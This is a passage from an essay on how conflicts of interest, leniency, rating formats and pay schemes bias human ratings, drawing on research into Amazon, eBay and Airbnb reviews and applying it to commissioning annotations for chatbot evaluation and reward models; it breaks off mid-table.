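Inflated ratings would do little harm if shoppers saw the disclosure and adjusted for it. Park and colleagues could test whether shoppers did this because Amazon banned incentivized reviews. Amazon stopped accepting new ones on October 3, 2016 and deleted the old ones gradually, and 35% of those in the sample were still on the site the following March. The researchers compared products that had lost some or all of their incentivized reviews with products that had lost none. The two groups' sales had followed similar trends in the six months before the ban, so the deletions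 probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, but it ranks products by sales, and a higher rank number means fewer sales. The rank numbers of products that lost reviews rose by 9.1% relative to the others, which would take a product from 1,000th place to about 1,091st. So the incentivized reviews had been raising sales even though they carried disclosures.

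Losing reviews might hurt sales even if the ratings had been fair, because shoppers like to see many reviews. Park and colleagues therefore split the affected products by how far their average rating dropped without the incentivized reviews. Products with larger drops lost more sales, which suggests that the inflated ratings affected sales, not just the number of reviews.

One-star reviews from verified buyers also fell by about 4% after the incentivized reviews disappeared. The decline remained after Park and colleagues accounted for sales rank, so fewer sales don't seem to fully explain it. Apparently some buyers had trusted the inflated ratings and been disappointed.

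Amazon didn't choose the reviews to delete at random, which weakens this comparison. Products with many incentivized reviews were more likely to lose some. A second comparison avoids the problem by using Amazon's British site, which didn't adopt the ban until November 22. For seven weeks, the same products were under the ban only in the United States. Their American rank numbers rose about 26% relative to the British ones, and their one-star reviews fell by about 7%. The sales estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 5% to 51%, but both effects are in the same direction as before.

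Shoppers could read the disclosure that a reviewer had been compensated and give the review less weight. A reward model normally learns from the labels alone, with no record of who paid for them or what the payer wanted, so it can't make that adjustment.

### Amazon as the commissioner

Amazon kept one kind of incentivized review after the ban. In its Vine programme, sellers supply free products, but Amazon invites the reviewers and distributes the goods. Reviewers pick one or two products a month from a list. Sellers don't know who the reviewers are, so they can't withhold rewards from harsh ones.

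Park and colleagues found no inflation in Vine reviews. Across 432 products, Vine ratings were 0.035 stars below ratings from verified reviews of the same product, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

This result is not directly comparable with the 0.48 stars because the two figures come from different kinds of products. The Vine estimate covers appliances and electronics that Consumer Reports, a product-testing organization, had scored for quality. Park and colleagues also had seller-commissioned reviews for 105 products from the same Consumer Reports collection, which allow a closer comparison. The table gives the gaps their estimates imply, assuming that inflation changes steadily with quality.

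| Product's quality within its category | Reviews commissioned by sellers | Vine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +0.49 stars | −0.03 stars |
| Middle | +0.30 stars | −0.03 stars |
| Highest | +0.12 stars | −0.04 stars |

The difference between the two systems is about a third of a star for a product of middling quality, instead of half a star. Product mix therefore explains part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. Some doubt remains because the 105 products and the 432 aren't the same set.

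Seller-commissioned reviews were most inflated for the worst products, where buyers most need a warning. One reason may be that ratings already close to five stars have little room to rise. If the same pattern held in a comparison of chatbots, favouritism would do the most damage when the commissioner's model is clearly worse.

Reviewer selection is harder to rule out. Park and colleagues had no group who had written both Vine and ordinary verified reviews, so they couldn't repeat the test that produced the 0.17 figure. Amazon may have invited stricter people, whose strictness offset some leniency towards free goods. The data also can't show which part of the arrangement produced Vine's result, because Vine both took the choice of reviewer away from the seller and removed the reviewer's reason to please the seller. A commissioner who copies only one of these changes can't be sure of getting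 the same result.

The verified-review average used as the benchmark for Vine is also too high, because sellers had secretly bought some of those reviews. This makes the 0.48 stars an underestimate, as Park and colleagues point out, but it also makes Vine look better than it should. The error is probably small. If one verified review in twenty were a bought five-star review, the benchmark would be about 0.05 stars too high.

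### Effects on the people nobody paid

Paid reviews can also affect unpaid reviewers. In the working paper *Platform Intervention and Ecosystem Response*, Park, Wu and colleagues (a different Park) used a language model to find disclosures in 15.3 million Amazon reviews from around the time of the ban. They then compared products that had relied on incentivized reviews with similar products that hadn't. After the ban, the affected products got 5% more organic reviews a week, and these were 9% longer. Ratings and tone stayed the same. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people are less inclined to review a product that already seems to have plenty of information.

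The result for length is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?* by Park, Aziz and Lee, used a different statistical method and found that organic reviews became shorter and less favourable after the ban. Only the increase in the number and helpfulness of reviews appears in both versions, and in the earlier one it faded with time. The earlier version also found that just 0.3% of Amazon's reviews carried a disclosure before the ban, so any effect was confined to the minority of products with many disclosed reviews.

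Annotators usually can't see one another's labels, so earlier answers give them no reason to hold back. A public site such as Arena might be different, because if it mixed paid votes into its public totals, volunteers could decide their votes weren't needed.

### Rebates without conditions

A payment from a seller can soften a customer's judgment even when she buys only once from a stranger and, unlike Amazon's reviewers, has no future free products to think about. Cabral and Li (2015), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, ran experiments on eBay in which buyers got a rebate for leaving feedback, whatever it said. Raising the rebate hardly made feedback more likely. But the 2012 version of the paper reports that buyers offered a rebate were less likely to leave negative feedback after slow shipping and more likely to leave positive feedback after fast shipping.

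Adding reviewers couldn't by itself reduce the share of all buyers who complained, so the result for slow shipping suggests that payment changed what buyers reported. Cabral and Li attribute this to reciprocity. For a commissioner, this means that paying regardless of the verdict isn't enough to prevent bias if the rater knows that the party she is judging is paying her.

Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, let sellers offer money for feedback, but Taobao decided whether a comment was informative enough to earn it, and critical comments could qualify. In *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020) found that items with a reward sold nearly 30% more and came from better sellers. They argue that only sellers with good products gain by paying for truthful reports, so shoppers can take the offer as a sign of quality. This works only if the seller can't choose which comments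 earn the reward. Because sellers chose whether to offer rewards, the study is better evidence about which sellers do so than about whether the feedback was unbiased.

An AI developer could send a similar signal by funding a test of its model and letting someone else choose the raters, the prompts and the results to publish.

### Paying for a particular verdict

At the other extreme, the seller pays only for praise. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in 2020. On an average day they found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. The reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded her. For about 15% of products the seller added a commission, averaging $6.24. Sellers asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting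 and to include photos, to make the reviews look organic.

Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers bought reviews. The number of weekly reviews roughly doubled, and the average rating rose but fell back within two to four weeks. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products had been overrated.

In this market, as in much annotation work, the rater delivers a verdict and the commissioner inspects it before paying. The Facebook scheme is corrupt because the commissioner checks whether the verdict is favourable.

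In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits businesses from offering money or other incentives on condition that a review expresses a particular sentiment, positive or negative. The ban took effect on October 21, 2024. In published answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff explain that the condition can be implied. For example, offering customers a $5 coupon to say how much they loved a restaurant would break the rule. Paying for five-star reviews is illegal even if the payment is disclosed.

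The rule allows payment for honest reviews. According to the staff answers, a business that merely expects a favourable review doesn't violate the rule, though it may be violating the broader law against deception. The rule might therefore not have stopped Amazon's old system, in which sellers picked reviewers with a record of positive reviews. Those reviews were half a star too high even though sellers never had to state a condition.

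Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave, that was mainly about false earnings claims. In April 2026 the FTC charged TruHeight, which sold supplements said to make children taller, with offering free or discounted products for five-star reviews and publishing thousands of reviews by its own employees. The FTC's final order requires TruHeight and its two principals to pay $750,000 of a $4 million judgment and bars them from buying reviews on the condition that they express a particular sentiment.

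Two later cases concern other parts of the rule. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes a May complaint against Premium Home Service, which allegedly posted five-star reviews of repair businesses that didn't exist. CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026) reports that the fashion retailer Shein agreed in November to pay $100 million over allegations that included late deliveries and suppressing critical reviews. The order still needs a judge's approval, according to China Money Network's *Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims* (2026). Of these four cases, only TruHeight's clearly involved rewards for favourable reviews, and its terms were explicit. The FTC has yet to show how it would prove an implied condition against a more careful company.

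The rule covers reviews published for consumers, so it probably doesn't apply to judgments that annotators give privately to a laboratory. But one section could still matter for AI, because it forbids a business from presenting an organization it controls as an independent source of opinions on products that include its own. That section would seem to cover a developer that secretly ran a chatbot leaderboard, but probably not one that openly hired a separate evaluation company, since hiring a company isn't the same as controlling it.

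### Who gains, and who hands out the next job

For each person or company between the laboratory and the annotator, the designer of a rating project can ask who gains from a favourable verdict and who decides whether the rater gets more work. In Amazon's old system, the seller did both. Under Vine, the seller still gains from praise, but Amazon decides who gets the next free product. Separating the two roles isn't always enough, because buyers on eBay went easy on the seller who had paid them even though nobody was offering further work. It also helps if the rater doesn't know who would gain from a favourable verdict.

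These lessons come from consumer reviews, and annotators may respond differently. A lab could test this by telling a random half of its annotators which answer came from the client's model and comparing their judgments with the other half's. The experiment would cost little compared with the half-million-dollar contracts that Lambert describes.

#### A developer compares its model with a rival's

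Suppose a developer hires a vendor to collect 1,000 comparisons between its new chatbot and a competitor's, and plans to advertise the result. The developer gains if its chatbot wins, the vendor wants another contract, and the annotator wants another project from the vendor. Everyone can tell which result the developer would prefer, even if nobody asks for it.

General leniency may cancel out in a comparison, but favouritism towards the client's model doesn't.

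The usual protection is to hide which model wrote which answer (blinding), as Petrova and colleagues did with their panel. The software should also place the client's answer on the left or right at random, since an annotator who learns that it is always on the left will know which answer is the client's.

Hiding names may not be enough. A chatbot may name its maker in an answer, and regular users can learn to recognize a model's favourite phrases and layouts. Suppose the two models are equally good, annotators recognize the client's in 20% of pairs, and when they do, they give it a quarter of the verdicts that would otherwise have gone to the rival. The client's share of wins is then

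0.5 + (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.525

With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone can easily move the result by three percentage points, so it could explain a 52.5% win rate. With 10,000 comparisons the margin shrinks to about one point, so buying more labels makes a false lead look real. A better use of the money is to ask annotators at the end which answers they think came from the client. If they guess right more often than chance, the blinding has failed, though this doesn't prove that their guesses affected their ratings.

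Even if the annotators are blinded, a vendor that knows which model belongs to the client can staff the project with people who liked that model's style on earlier jobs, much as sellers returned to reviewers who had reviewed them favorably. The developer and vendor should agree on the pool of annotators before any judgments are in, and software should assign pairs to annotators at random. Random assignment also stops anyone from sending the client's weakest answers to the most lenient annotators.

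The same goes for discarding labels. Most projects discard some for good reasons, such as carelessness, but Ghafouri and colleagues showed that which ones they drop can reverse the majority view on a prompt. A developer that tries several filters after seeing the result can probably find one that gives the result it prefers. NVIDIA's practice of keeping the three verdicts that agree best is safer in this respect because it depends on agreement, not on which model won. A commissioner can write such a rule in advance and have someone who can't see the models' names apply it.

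Even honest labels can mislead if the developer chooses which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the highest score would be expected to lie about two standard errors above the true value, enough to pass for a real improvement. This can happen even if no voter is biased or paid. Similarly, Shein allegedly hid critical reviews, which can mislead customers even if every published review is genuine. A developer can avoid the problem by declaring in advance how many versions it will test and publishing every score.

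Giving the whole job to an independent evaluator deals with several of these problems. The evaluator picks the prompts, hires the annotators and publishes the result whoever wins. But Vine's success may depend on Amazon having so many sellers that it can risk disappointing any one of them, and AI evaluators don't have that many customers. Arena has no model of its own to promote, but a few large developers could matter more to its testing business than any single seller does to Amazon. Even Amazon isn't entirely neutral, since it takes a share of sales, and He and colleagues note that a platform may profit from inflated reviews if they lead people to buy more.

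A payer's independence also depends on the question being asked. Prolific has a commercial interest in recruited panels but no chatbot to promote, so that interest matters little to readers who only want to know which model it ranked first.

When a developer tests its model privately to decide whether to release it, an inflated score hurts the company as a whole, but the team that built the model may still want a good score. It would be sensible to let people outside that team choose the vendor and decide which labels to discard.

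#### A vendor gets paid for what the laboratory accepts

A conflict of interest can arise even when neither the laboratory buying training labels nor the annotator cares which answer wins a particular comparison. Suppose the laboratory pays its vendor only for the labels it accepts. The vendor loses money whenever a label is rejected, so the verdict that benefits the vendor is whichever one passes inspection.

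A laboratory might check labels against its own staff's judgments, and a careful annotator might honestly disagree with the staff on 20 of every 100 pairs. If she reports her own views, the vendor can lose payment for 20 labels. If she learns to guess what the staff would say and is right on half of the disputed pairs, the vendor can lose payment for only 10. The vendor therefore has good reason to give her more work and to drop a colleague who doesn't learn to do the same. The laboratory loses ten honest disagreements, which may have been the most useful labels in the batch if its staff have unusual tastes. But because it sees agreement rise from 80% to 90%, it concludes that quality has improved.

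The vendor's quality reviewers can't be relied on to stop this. They work for the vendor, which loses money on each label they reject unless the laboratory would have rejected it anyway. They will also tend to learn the laboratory's tastes and pass them on to annotators as instructions.

Part of the remedy is to accept or reject an annotator's work based on how she did it, not on which answer she chose. In Meta's project, auditors graded the written explanations, so in principle two annotators could choose different answers and both pass. Some auditors came from the laboratory and didn't depend on the vendor for their next job. An auditor may still find an explanation more convincing when she agrees with it, which is a reason to hide the annotator's choice where the explanation makes sense without it.

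The laboratory should also choose at random which labels to audit, because a vendor that picks the sample will pick its best work. It should keep the labels it rejects and compare them with the ones it accepts. For example, if raters chose the longer answer much more often in the rejected labels, the acceptance test may be rejecting labels because of the rater's taste instead of carelessness.

A laboratory could go further and pay for every completed label, accepted or not. The vendor would then have no reason to guess what the laboratory wants, but also no reason to remove annotators who click at random. A compromise is to pay for all work that meets agreed standards of care, including honest verdicts that the laboratory later decides not to use. Lambert describes buyers who expect to discard much of the early data, which suggests that some waste is normal while a laboratory works out its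 instructions. If the vendor has to pay for that waste, it will probably try to recover the money from its annotators.

Sometimes workers are paid for an unfavourable verdict. The worker in Reboot's essay, whose pay depended on the model struggling, had a reason to write trick or ambiguous questions. The FTC's rule treats payment for negative reviews the same as payment for positive ones, and a laboratory could adopt that principle. It can reward workers for finding real failures, as long as someone else decides whether the model failed and is paid the same either way.

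## Choosing a rating format that limits leniency

Raters can be too generous even when nobody rewards them for it. On one large website for hiring freelancers, clients gained nothing obvious by praising a worker after the job was done, yet ratings rose until most jobs received a perfect score.

### How five stars became normal

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied that site. The share of jobs rated exactly five stars rose from 33% at the start of their data to 85% at the end. Better workers could explain some of the rise. To find out how much, the researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict star ratings from clients' comments, then ran it on later reviews. Over about ten years the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. So about two-thirds of the increase came from clients giving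 more stars for the same kind of comment. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Clients may also have written kinder comments about the same quality of work, as reviewers do when they expect a reward. If so, leniency accounts for more than two-thirds of the increase.

The site also asked clients for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other clients. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of the clients who said they would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% still publicly gave at least four stars.

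A client might hide her real opinion because she fears an angry worker, or because she doesn't want to damage his career. In March 2015 the site made a change that helped to tell these motives apart. It began showing each worker's average private score on his profile, updating it only after five new scores. Bad private feedback could now hurt the worker, but he still couldn't trace it to a client. Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the comments barely changed. The rise was small, about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, but fear of retaliation alone shouldn't have produced it. Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to guilt, though they acknowledge that workers may have started telling clients how much the private scores mattered.

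They also offer a simple model. A client who received bad work gives a good rating anyway if

h ≤ c × Δw

where h is what she gains from being honest, Δw is the pay the worker would lose from a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss she feels as her own. Suppose half of all workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. If every client is honest, a worker with a good rating can expect to earn 0.68 of the value of a successful job and one with a bad rating 0.32, so Δw is 0.36. If nearly everyone praises bad work, a good rating reveals almost nothing and is worth only 0.5, which cuts Δw to 0.18. With only two grades, then, inflation weakens its own cause. The steady climb needs a scale with more grades. Once most workers have five stars, four stars turns from praise into a warning, and a client who would once have given four now has a reason to give five.

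The model predicts less inflation for products because few people feel guilty about giving them low scores. Annotators comparing chatbot answers have nobody to hurt either, and the Arena voters whom Chen and colleagues followed became harsher over time. The freelancers' situation is much more like that of annotators who review one another, as the worker in Reboot's essay did for half her tasks. If a colleague can lose her job over a low score, a commissioner should expect reviewers' scores to rise and shouldn't take the rise as proof of better work.

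### Hiding the first review

Airbnb hosts and guests rate each other, and until 2014 each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. A guest who complained first could expect a bad review in return. In an experiment in spring 2014, Airbnb hid some reviews until both sides had written theirs or two weeks had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that the share of guests' ratings with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

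Hiding the first review also removed some undeserved low ratings. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%. In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) attribute this drop to guests no longer retaliating against hosts who had criticized them. The average rating from guests still fell, but only by 0.25%. According to Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, the new system didn't make it easier for guests to avoid bad listings.

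The small effect fits the evidence from the freelancing site, where ratings inflated even though reviews had been hidden in the same way from the start. Hiding reviews prevents retaliation, but it doesn't reduce the guilt people feel about leaving a bad one. For annotation, the equivalent precaution is to hide an annotator's and her quality reviewer's scores from each other until both have submitted them. This is easy and worth doing, but a reviewer who knows that her score affects someone's pay may still be too lenient.

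### What cancels in a comparison

How much leniency matters depends on what the commissioner does with the ratings. Suppose an annotator values every answer at b more than it deserves. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between two rewards affects her choice, and the gap becomes

(rA + b) − (rB + b) = rA − rB

If raters are equally lenient toward two answers, the leniency cancels out when the answers are compared, however large it is, but it remains when a developer compares a rating with a fixed pass mark. If an answer deserves 3.8 on average and raters add 0.3, it scores 4.1 and clears a pass mark of 4. Arena's voters fit this pattern, since they became more willing to reject both answers but no worse at picking the stronger one.

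The cancellation works only if the same person judges both answers. If an annotator who adds 0.5 to every score rates answer A and one who adds nothing rates answer B, A gets an unearned lead of 0.5. The cancellation also fails near the top of a scale. If an annotator adds 0.3 to two answers that deserve 4.9 and 4.4, the five-star limit holds the first to 5 while the second rises to 4.7, so the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. By the end of the freelancing data, more than four-fifths of the ratings were in the top quarter-star of the scale, and no statistical correction can recover differences that clients never recorded.

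### Biases that follow a feature

Comparing two answers does not remove a bias that favours one of them. Suppose the shorter answer is better by 0.5, so that careful people choose it 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, of the time. If annotators also favour the other answer by 0.8 because it is longer, the gap becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the shorter answer's share falls to 43%, and a reward model trained on these choices would score the worse answer higher.

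Position is the easiest such feature to deal with. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answers may have come from stronger models more often, or the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression. Showing the answers in random order stops position from favouring either model on average. Length and tone are harder to deal with because they are part of the answer, so changing the order doesn't remove their effect.

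*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that comparison can make these biases worse. When two answers sit side by side, small differences in tone or style stand out even if they hardly matter, and judges are more likely to favour longer answers. But that paper tested AI judges, and people may behave differently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared plain chatbot answers with ones personalized using their own details. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42%, and rated the two about equal the rest of the time. Automatic judges chose the personalized answers substantially more often than the users did. A commissioner therefore can't use an AI judge's biases to estimate those of its human annotators.

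Annotators who are untrained or short of time may be especially prone to favor answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user. They can see at a glance that an answer is long, but checking whether it is right may take several minutes. If they can't check a claim, they may mistake a confident tone for expertise. An answer that agrees with the user may also seem better to an annotator who shares the user's opinion or wrote the prompt. These are reasons to look for the biases, but they don't show whether or how much the biases affect ratings.

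A commissioner can measure annotators' bias toward longer answers by making two versions of the same answer, one padded with sentences that add nothing, and asking annotators to choose. Since the content is equal, any departure from an even split is bias. If annotators choose the padded version 60% of the time, the bias is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 on the reward scale, which is enough to reverse any comparison in which the shorter answer is better by less than that. The same method works for tone, by removing hedges that the facts don't require, and for agreement, by changing which opinion the user expresses. Running the test on both rushed and unhurried annotators would show whether haste increases the bias.

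The developer could then subtract the estimated value of length from the reward model's scores. The padded pairs are worth the extra effort because longer answers in ordinary pairs may win by containing more information. Subtracting a value estimated from ordinary pairs would then penalize useful detail.

### Do raters agree more when they compare?

Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect annotators to agree more about which answer is better than about how many points each deserves. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for luck:

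κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Two annotators who agree on 75% of pairs, when luck would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Two studies had the same people judge the same material with both ratings and pairwise comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 15 experts each judge 50 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brushwork and composition, scoring them from one to five and comparing them in pairs. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 graduate students do the same with 720 pairs of chatbot answers. The painting study used Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

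| Material and measure | Single ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings, Kendall's W | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot answers, kappa on the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Chatbot answers, kappa on which answer won | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparison clearly helped with the paintings, most of all on subjective qualities such as artistic conception. It made little difference with the chatbot answers, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference data was of higher quality. The results may differ partly because Zhao and colleagues compared complete rankings, each built from hundreds of choices, so individual errors could average out, whereas the students' kappas compare single verdicts. The experts also had named qualities to judge, while the students were told only to rate "quality".

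The experts made 45,900 comparisons to produce those rankings but gave only 3,750 scores. The rankings kept their advantage in agreement when the researchers matched the number of judgments, but anyone commissioning a fine-grained ranking this way should still budget for many comparisons.

The format also changes the answers people give. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's ratings into a preference, that preference matched the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different students choosing directly agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format changed the answer about as often as changing the person did. Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in the same format three days later and made the same choice 68% of the time.

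Seeing another answer can change the score an annotator gives. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores for answers shown one at a time with scores for answers shown side by side. The two methods gave different results for 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because annotators noticed different qualities when they had something to compare. A commissioner shouldn't treat labels from the two formats as interchangeable.

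### Recording how strong a preference is

A plain choice between A and B does not record how much better the winner is, so many projects ask raters for that too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one answer "much better" chose the same side again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". These figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if stronger ratings reflect greater certainty.

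Developers often discard this information. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even projects that collected detailed scales have reduced each verdict to a win or a loss before training the reward model. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead gave a "much better" verdict three times the weight of a "slightly better" one in training, the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference was stronger brought no improvement.

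Comparing two answers cancels out an annotator's leniency, but a strength scale still picks up her tendency to give emphatic verdicts. If one annotator says "much better" whenever another would say "slightly better", weighting by strength gives her three times the other's influence. A difference between vendors, like the one in NVIDIA's later dataset, could have this effect across a whole project. Judging the strength of each verdict against what is usual for that annotator would reduce the problem, as long as annotators receive similar mixtures of tasks.

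### Allowing ties

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues didn't let annotators rate two good answers as equal, because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. This uncovered some, with annotators showing a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had received the same helpfulness score. But on 22% of tasks, annotators disagreed and their ratings averaged out to no preference, so NVIDIA left these tasks out of training. Some of these disagreements probably arose because annotators thought the answers were equally good but had to choose one.

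When people can declare a tie, they often do. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. When they did choose, they agreed with an AI judge of correctness 72% of the time. Ties are still usable data. Zhao and colleagues used the statistician Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry, which gives a tie its own probability, highest when the two rewards are equal. That probability also depends only on the difference between the rewards, so constant leniency still cancels.

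A tie can mean that both answers are excellent or that both are dangerous. A form can separate these cases by offering "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable", but the annotator then has to apply a standard and can again be lenient. Developers should use such a form to find pairs that need a closer look, not to measure the share of unacceptable pairs.

### Writing the standard down

Written criteria, often called a rubric, tell annotators what each score means. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a sample scale on which five means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and three means "acceptable, but nothing special". Such a scale is better than unlabelled stars, but two annotators can still disagree about what counts as notably helpful.

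Splitting the score into parts isn't enough either. The freelancing site had clients rate six things separately, including skills, communication and keeping to schedule, and its ratings still inflated. Criteria probably limit leniency best when they are factual. For example, "Does the answer recommend more than the maximum dose?" leaves a generous annotator less room for leniency than "How safe is the answer?"

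Agreement between raters is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of criteria. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared items on four stated criteria, with two kinds of tie, and reached a kappa of 0.71. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters per item judged conversations about dementia care and reached 0.52. Good care is more subjective, so kappa might have differed even with equally precise instructions.

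High agreement can also result from filtering, because discarding disagreements is bound to raise it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after NVIDIA removed outlying verdicts, widely disputed pairs and pairs with no overall preference. A buyer comparing vendors should therefore ask for the figure before filtering.

### Training labels and safety verdicts

Pairwise choices with a strength scale and a tie option are a sensible default for training a chatbot on general quality. They show which of two answers to favour, as training requires, without annotators having to share a standard. Single ratings are a reasonable alternative if the same annotator scores both answers. A reward model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained only on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for one trained on strength-weighted comparisons. Training on ratings first and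 comparisons second reached 93.7%. Constant leniency does little harm even to ratings, because adding 0.3 to every reward doesn't change which answer scores higher.

Whatever the format, the developer should keep each annotator's verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed on which was better as when they agreed, even if the models had learned from every annotator's label. Training a chatbot on such rewards pushes it about as strongly towards a disputed answer as towards one that everybody likes.

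Safety decisions need a different rating format, because a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is safe. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose, a comparison still ranks one above the other, and a model can win most of its comparisons against a worse model while remaining unfit for release. Annotators should judge each answer by itself against factual criteria, and the developer should count failures instead of averaging scores. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 4, so an answer with one serious fault can still reach a pass mark of 4.

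If a developer has to use a numerical pass mark, it needs to estimate how lenient its annotators are. Zhao and colleagues suggest a way to do this: they used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points, and fitted the rankings from the comparisons to them. A developer could have specialists score a set of answers in advance and mix these into the annotators' work. If the specialists' average for these answers is 3.8 and the annotators' is 4.1, the pass mark should go up by 0.3. This correction assumes that annotators are equally lenient about other answers and that the specialists weren't lenient themselves, so it is worth choosing specialists from outside the team that built the model and including answers close to the pass mark, where a small error changes the decision.

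## Setting the unit of pay, the rate and the quota

A vendor can pay annotators for their time or their output, and can add targets and time limits to either. The choice matters because judging two answers well takes time, and the label doesn't show whether the annotator took it.

### When haste pays

Suppose a vendor pays a piece rate of $3 for each accepted comparison. An annotator who reads both answers and checks the facts needs 12 minutes per comparison, so she completes five an hour and earns $15. If she skims and guesses, she needs four minutes, so she completes 15 an hour and earns $45.

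The vendor will presumably refuse to pay for some bad work. Say it accepts 95% of careful labels, so careful work really earns $14.25 an hour. If it accepts a share a of hasty labels, haste earns 45a, and care pays better only if

45a < 14.25, or a < 0.32

So the vendor would have to reject more than two-thirds of hasty labels before careful work paid better. That is hard when each task is a choice between two answers, because someone who clicks at random picks the better one half the time. It is also hard if the vendor checks only a sample, because even if its checks caught every hasty label they covered, it would have to check about 68% of all labels.

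Raising the rate doesn't help by itself. At $6 per comparison, careful work earns $28.50 an hour and hasty work earns $90a, so the threshold is still 32%. A higher rate encourages care only if the annotator could lose her job for careless work, because the job is then worth more to her.

A piece rate also gives hasty annotators more influence over the data. Suppose half the annotators are careful and judge 90% of items properly (an η of 0.9), while the other half hurry and judge only 30% properly. The average annotator has an η of 0.6, but the hasty ones produce three-quarters of the labels, so the average label has an η of 0.45, half that of a careful label. Halving η means a developer needs about four times as many labels to detect the same preference. At $3 each, four labels cost $12, so the developer would save money by paying anything less than $12 for one careful label.

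### Paying for what can be counted

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides her effort between several parts of a job, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays more for the part it can measure, she shifts effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get better scores but less of what the test leaves out. In annotation, it is easier to count labels than to measure how carefully a rater chose them.

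A simplified version of their result, ignoring risk, gives the best piece rate when the employer can't measure care at all:

best piece rate = v − (c × d)

Here v is the value of one more label to the developer, c is the minutes of care the annotator takes from her other labels to produce it, and d is the value of each of those minutes. If an extra label is worth $4 and takes five minutes of care worth $0.50 each, the best piece rate is $1.50, and a fixed wage should make up the rest of her pay. If each minute is worth $0.80 or more, the best piece rate is zero and the developer should pay only for time. In the full model, the best piece rate is lower still when output depends partly on luck, because workers dislike uncertain pay.

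This argument for a fixed wage assumes that workers take some care even when nobody pays them for it. If annotators guess whenever no one is checking, an hourly wage only makes them guess more slowly. So it matters whether people are careful of their own accord, and whether payment makes them less careful. Researchers have looked for such effects in consumer reviews, where they can compare paid reviews with unpaid ones.

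### What rewards do to the text of reviews

Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms*, compared offering customers payment for reviews with telling them what other customers do, which psychologists call a social norm. They randomly divided 2,000 customers of a Chinese children's clothing shop into five groups and sent four of them a text message asking for a review. Some messages offered a ¥10 coupon, worth about $1.50, and some mentioned that 3,786 other buyers had written reviews in the past month.

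| Message | Customers who wrote a review | Length compared with the plain request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | About the same |
| Plain request | 7% | – |
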